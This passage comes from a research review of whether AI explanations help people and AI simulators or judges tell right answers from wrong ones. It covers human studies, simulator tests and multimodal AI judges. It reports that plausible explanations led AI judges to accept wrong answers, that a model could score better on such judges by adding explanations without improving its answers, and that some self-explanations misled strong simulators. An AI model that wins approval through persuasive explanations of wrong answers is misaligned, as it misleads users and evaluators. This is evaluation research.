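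AI explanations made no significant difference in that analysis, and the researchers suggest that the field pay less attention to them. Their newer analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers experiments with generative AI, and AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data. Across 420 papers, human-AI teams again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (by 0.35). In this analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). That result is exploratory and compares different experiments, so the ones with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. Haag's comparison is more informative because both groups received AI advice.

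These averages measure overall performance, which depends on both d' and c. If the advice in an experiment is right about half the time, explanations can make people much more likely to accept it while barely changing the share of correct decisions, as in the middle row of the used-car calculation. A small average effect therefore doesn't mean explanations have little effect on people's behavior.

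### Contradictions and sources in text answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 participants eight difficult factual questions each, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. They varied whether the answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
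|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The first two values of d' are negative because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

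Explanations alone mainly made people more likely to accept answers. Their effect on d' was about as large as its standard error. Sources raised d' by almost half a standard deviation, and people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered "yes" to whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002).

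The contradictions arose on their own in three questions, rather than being assigned at random, and the wrong answers to those questions may have been easier to spot for other reasons. No right answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more suspicious. If a careless contradiction in the explanation of a right answer put people off just as much, c would rise but d' would not.

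### Reasons that people can check against the image

The strongest argument for explanations is that they can point users to evidence. Mishra and colleagues draw on Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's argument that an explanation is most useful when it lets people verify the answer. Such an explanation should raise d' rather than just lower c, because checking the stated reason helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

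VQA seems well suited to this, since the image is usually in view. Suppose the question is whether a shop is open, and the model answers "no, because the sign on the door says closed". A user who had overlooked the sign can now check it, and has good reason to reject the answer if it reads "open". A heat map over the door would direct the user to the same place, but it would make no claim about the sign that the user could find to be false.

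To help people judge an answer, an explanation must be easier to check than the answer. People can already see what color a hydrant is, so "because the body of the hydrant is red" doesn't help them. In Sieker and colleagues' experiment with color-blind VQA systems, people noticed that the explanations didn't match the pictures, but they recognized most of the wrong answers even without explanations.

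The experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they have sources to check. When people opened at least one link, they gave the right answer to 37.0% of the questions that the AI had got wrong, compared with 24.2% when they ignored the links. These people chose to click, so they may already have been more careful or more doubtful. Relying on users to check also has limits, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and even those who did mostly stayed with the wrong answer. The links were real and generally accurate, which is not always true of sources that an AI supplies.

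For images, the best evidence comes from the meal photographs used by Buçinca and colleagues. The rates given earlier correspond to a d' of 1.10 and a c of −0.22 with the example plates, and a d' of 0.83 and a c of −0.46 with the ingredient lists. Participants could compare the plates with the photographed meal and see when they didn't belong together. They could also have checked the ingredient list against the photograph, but the lists apparently helped them less. People may skip such a check, particularly if the explanation reads like a finished conclusion. In *Believing without Seeing*, a second model did the checking, which helped even people who couldn't see the image.

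The used-car experiment suggests a further condition, which is that a true detail helps only if it largely settles the question, as the sign on the shop door does. Mishra and colleagues think that their explanations failed to improve discrimination because they described the AI's reasoning and added no evidence about the car. Yet buyers could check many of the details. The explanations of the verdicts from photographs, for instance, could mention only the car's visible condition. A buyer could confirm that the paint was unscratched and still not know whether the price was fair.

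None of these experiments compared explanations that people could check against an image with otherwise similar explanations that they couldn't check. The argument for checkable explanations is therefore based on results from text answers and on comparisons between kinds of explanation that also differed in other ways.

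## Using AI models in place of human participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive. By the earlier calculation, showing that an effect is negligible can take about 91 people per condition, and each additional explanation or model requires another group. Many researchers therefore give the participants' task to AI models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected about 400,000 pairs of predictions this way in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compared with 28,000 responses in the 2018 experiment.

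With AI models, no information carries over from earlier trials unless the experimenter supplies it. The same model can predict an answer without an explanation and then with one in a new session, so the two conditions don't need separate participants.

An AI model used as a simulator replaces a participant in a prediction study and predicts the tested model's answers. One used as a judge replaces a rater or a user, and scores an answer or decides whether to accept it. Some papers call both "judges", but they fail in different ways. A simulator may predict well without using the explanation, while a judge may accept a wrong answer because of the explanation.

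### A simulation test, step by step

Mayne and colleagues tested whether AI models' explanations of their own answers help simulators predict their other answers. One of their tasks was to decide whether a patient has heart disease:

1. The tested model reads a description of a patient, answers yes or no, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
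3. A simulator reads the first description, the model's answer and the second description, and predicts the model's answer for the second patient.
4. The simulator predicts again, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The tested model answers for the second patient, and the researchers check both predictions.

The study used seven datasets, including income records and moral dilemmas for driverless cars, with 1,000 pairs of cases from each. The cases came from real data because automatic edits can produce nonsense, such as a medically impossible patient. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used five smaller models as simulators.

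A simulator that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the simulation gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (100% − accuracy without it)

For Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised the simulators' accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. The simulators therefore made 36.5% fewer errors (10.8 / 29.6), a figure called the normalized gain. This was the largest normalized gain, and the smallest was 11.0%, for the smallest model. The plain gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A paper should report both figures, because a normalized gain can look impressive when there were few errors to remove.

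### Where the gain comes from

All five simulators gained from the explanations, but the two that predicted best without them gained least. The last column follows from the published accuracies:

| Simulator | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 points | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points | 33% |
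| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 points | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 points | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 points | 23% |

Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the simulators, which apparently tended to predict that an altered case would get a different answer. When the tested model gave the same answer to both the original and altered cases, simulators wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. People may not share this bias, and if they don't, the same explanations would help them less.

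Any sensible explanation might also help, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The tested models' own explanations did slightly better in all five families. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 family, where the normalized gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across the families, the substitutes provided roughly nine tenths of the gain. Mayne and colleagues see the remainder as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The nine tenths matter more to an experimenter because they are not specific to the tested model.

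Explanations also failed in some cases that the averages don't show. On the moral dilemmas, the average normalized gain was only 6.0%, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions clearly worse (−30.4%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

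Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. These figures probably overstate the harm, since they include any cases that all five simulators would have got wrong even without the explanation.

The huge number of predictions makes the results look more general than they are. The predictions come from only five simulators, and adding more items will not show how a sixth would perform. The human studies that treated many trials by one person as independent had the same problem.

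### Explanations that misled stronger simulators

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used harder cases. An AI investigator searched a model's replies for unexpected behavior and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 replies it misstated the range of numbers the function produces. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 replies.

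The simulator, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original exchange and a proposed edit, then estimated how likely the edit was to change the behavior. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools that translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into words. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. The researchers got the same result with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as simulators.

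The simulator changed some predictions because of the tools, but the good and bad changes offset each other. The tools' output usually included both the edited detail and the behavior, but rarely connected them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the outputs about edits that mattered contained a statement that one caused the other. A heat map has a similar limitation, since it can mark the hydrant without showing what the model would answer if the hydrant were black.

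This result doesn't contradict the one by Mayne and colleagues, because the tools' output is not a model's own explanation. Karvonen and colleagues ran another experiment that is closer to Mayne's, in which they trained models to explain their own behavior, using the investigator's findings as examples. These explanations helped weak simulators predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The same explanations can therefore pass or fail a test depending on the simulator, and a paper that reports results from only one simulator can't show this.

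Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged self-knowledge and found none. They trained two models on data about their own and each other's behavior, and each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own.

### Which kind of explanation helps a simulator

In their June 2026 study, Hong and Roth compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one passage of text. GPT-5 mini predicted the answers of three small language models. Some explanations came from the tested model itself. Others came from a method that removes or alters parts of the passage to find which parts influence the answer most. The last column gives the range across the three models:

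| Explanation | Source | Gain in exactly matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Tested model | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | Influence method | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| Most influential sentence and words, quoted | Influence method | 8.1 to 8.9 points |
| Reason written after the answer | Tested model | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| Influential parts, rewritten fluently by a language model | Influence method | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
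| Most influential words, quoted | Influence method | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

The fluent rewrites helped much less than simply quoting a sentence. This matters for VQA because someone has to describe a heat map in words before a text-only simulator can use it, and these results suggest that the wording could determine whether the map appears to help.

Some of step-by-step reasoning's lead may come from leakage, where the reasoning reveals the model's answer to the second question. In one successful prediction, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes a statement that the passage doesn't mention that office. Given this statement, a simulator needs little understanding of the model to predict that it will decline to answer.

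Other studies found different results for the two kinds of self-explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, step-by-step reasoning and reasons written afterwards were about equally useful to simulators. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models gave users worked better than their reasoning traces, which were more than five times as long. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. In the June study, both questions were about the same passage, so long reasoning could supply facts for the second answer. When the questions are about two different patients, a short statement of what matters to the model's answers may be more useful.

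### Simulators that answer the question themselves

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested simulators that predicted the output of text classifiers. The simulators could score well without explanations, and adding explanations often did not change their predictions. On one set of film reviews, simulators almost always predicted the true category, whatever other information they were given, so they predicted almost none of the classifier's errors.

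Under these conditions, good and bad explanations can get the same score. One task was to use short biographies to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation method linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another produced a concept about professors and scholarships. Both scored 71.2%. Instructing the simulator to imitate the classifier didn't solve the problem and generally lowered scores. Explanations made the clearest difference on tasks the simulator could not easily do itself, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance.

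Replacing the category names with neutral labels stops simulators from answering directly, but it rewards the leakage described earlier. The paper recommends including many of the tested model's errors, choosing tasks that the simulator can't solve from general knowledge, repeating the test often enough for stable results, reporting effect sizes, and reporting results separately for several simulators. Using several simulators gives limited protection, because three of the paper's simulators, from different companies, made the same prediction about 85% of the time. All of them had at most 15 billion parameters and worked without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may make better use of explanations and may also be better at solving the task themselves.

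Taken together, the simulator studies suggest five comparisons:

| What the simulator gets, or how it predicts | What the score reveals |
|---|---|
| The task only | How far it gets by answering the questions itself |
| The task and examples of the tested model's answers | What explanations have to improve on |
| An explanation that only gives away the answer or the labels | How well pure leakage scores |
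| Another model's explanation of the same answer | How much of the gain is not specific to the tested model |
| Always the tested model's most frequent answer | The highest score possible when the model's answers vary |

Mayne and colleagues calculated the last of these for two models. For Qwen3-32B, the normalized gain was 35.6%. Even a perfect simulator could have reached only 77.8%, because the model sometimes changed its answer when asked again.

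All these simulator studies used text or tables. In a VQA version, the simulator would also need the image, and a current vision-language model can usually answer a simple question about an image, such as the color of a hydrant, without an explanation. It might also make the same mistakes as the tested model, particularly if both come from the same developer, and would then predict those mistakes without using the explanations.

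### Do simulators predict as people do?

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the 2026 study that tested 28 people, also gave the task to two simulators, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people's yes/no predictions 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. GPT-4.1, the stronger model, agreed with people no more often. Its rate was 56.6% both with and without explanations, based on averaging the published figures for the seven question types.

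With only two possible answers, 60% is low. Two observers who predict independently of each other will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

expected agreement = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

If people's errors and the simulator's were independent, the two would agree on a fraction ah + (1 − a)(1 − h) of questions, where a is the simulator's accuracy and h is people's. Without explanations, people were right 61.4% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on about 84% of the questions it was willing to answer, though that figure comes from the full set of questions. The expected agreement is then 0.84 × 0.614 + 0.16 × 0.386, or about 58%, which is close to the observed 60%. A simulator like this therefore can't indicate which items people will get wrong.

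The gains from explanations differed even more. People gained 2 points, GPT-4.1 about 15 and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 31. But people always had to choose an answer, while the simulators could give no prediction, which counted as wrong. When GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to questions with a changed quantity, step-by-step explanations raised its overall accuracy from 45.8% to 76.9%. This gain came from making predictions on 88% of the questions instead of 54%. Its accuracy on those predictions fell slightly, from 86.8% to 85.8%. In this example, the explanations made the simulator answer more often but not more accurately, much as they raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy.

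A fair comparison would force simulators to choose too. Until someone makes that comparison, a gain of 15 or 30 points for a simulator is no reason to expect a similar gain for people.

### AI judges of VQA answers

AI judges already score other models' answers during training and evaluation. Because they can check an answer against the image, they are more flexible than measures such as BERTScore, which did not detect the fault in the color-blind systems. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations interfere with that check.

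They used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered each question, correctly in 84 cases and wrongly in 96. Fourteen vision-language models then judged the answers. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, but not the correct answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers counted the two favorable verdicts as acceptance. Only the explanation varied:

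| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Reason written after the answer | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% |

On average, the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected fell by 12.7 points when they saw a reason and by 13.8 points when they saw step-by-step reasoning. The share of right answers they accepted rose by about 11 points. The decision criterion c fell by 0.39 and 0.45 respectively, so the judges became more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Average d' rose by less than 0.1, which could be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that they became better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The used-car experiment found a similar but smaller shift in people.

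Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points from 58.3%, because the gains on right answers nearly made up for the losses on wrong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the change, and a model could get better scores by adding explanations without improving its answers. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend reporting judgments of right and wrong answers separately, together with d' and c.

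Two control conditions show that the judges responded to the content of the explanations, not just to the extra text. Empty explanations, which sounded like reasons but contained nothing about the question, made the judges slightly less likely to accept answers (c rose by 0.08). Explanations taken from other questions in the same field made all fourteen judges much less likely to accept answers (c rose by 0.95 on average), and their rejection rate for right answers rose by 30.7 percentage points. The judges could evidently detect whether an explanation supported the answer, but they were much worse at checking the explanation against the image.

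People may respond differently to empty explanations than AI models do. In the nutrition app experiment, placebo explanations raised people's stated trust almost as much as real ones did. An experimenter who tested a placebo only on AI judges could wrongly conclude that it doesn't raise people's stated trust.

### Judges that resisted, and a box that made things worse

The averages hide large differences between judges. These are the results for four of them, without an explanation and then with a reason written after the answer, with d' and c calculated from the published rates:

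| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3% → 95.2% | 59.4% → 82.3% | 0.58 → 0.74 | −0.53 → −1.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.5% → 91.7% | 64.6% → 72.9% | 0.94 → 0.78 | −0.84 → −1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% → 89.3% | 38.5% → 32.3% | 1.60 → 1.70 | −0.51 → −0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.4% → 83.3% | 71.9% → 61.5% | 0.17 → 0.67 | −0.67 → −0.63 |

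Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted fewer wrong answers with explanations than without. The content of the explanations had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its accuracy without explanations was close to chance, and on a second set of images explanations made it more likely to accept wrong answers. Explanations affected the open models most, lowering the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by about 20 percentage points. These models had between 2 and 32 billion parameters. The figures for any single judge are rough because there were fewer than a hundred right answers and fewer than a hundred wrong ones.

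On the second set of images, twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a written reason. They rejected 50.3% when the written reason came with a visual explanation, a red box around the object that the answer named. The box correctly marked an object in the picture, but that object was not the answer to the question. A heat map centered on the wrong object might have the same effect.

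Telling AI judges to decide conservatively does not reliably make them reject more wrong answers. Cai and colleagues gave ten judges this instruction in a test with explanations written to persuade. Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate for wrong answers rose by 22.7 points, but InternVL3.5-8B's fell by 1.0 point.

### When a model is enough

AI models are useful for screening when a person can check a sample of their decisions and mistakes do little harm. A vision-language model can flag explanations that misdescribe the image, as GPT-4o did in *Believing without Seeing*. A simulator given only the explanation can flag leakage, and one given only the question can identify items that are too easy to be informative. A developer with thirty versions of a rationale prompt can use simulators to drop those whose explanations do no better than another model's, then test the rest on people.

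This kind of screening can discard explanations that would have helped people. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the five AI simulators gave fairly similar rankings of how well 18 models explained themselves, with a concordance of 0.75, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But people might rank the explanations differently. It is safer to discard explanations for a specific fault, such as a false detail, than for a low score alone.

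Developers should not use an AI judge to decide which explanations are good enough to show to users, because it would tend to favor explanations that make answers look right, even when the answers are wrong. If they only need to know whether the answers are correct, they should give the judge the answers without the explanations.

Experimenters still need human participants to find out whether users become overconfident, skip long explanations, or learn a model's habits from fifty examples with feedback. Before relying on a simulator for part of such a study, they can give people and the simulator the same items, require both to choose an answer, and compare how much each kind of explanation improves their predictions. The percentage of matching predictions is less informative, since a simulator could agree with people on most items and still benefit from explanations that don't help people.
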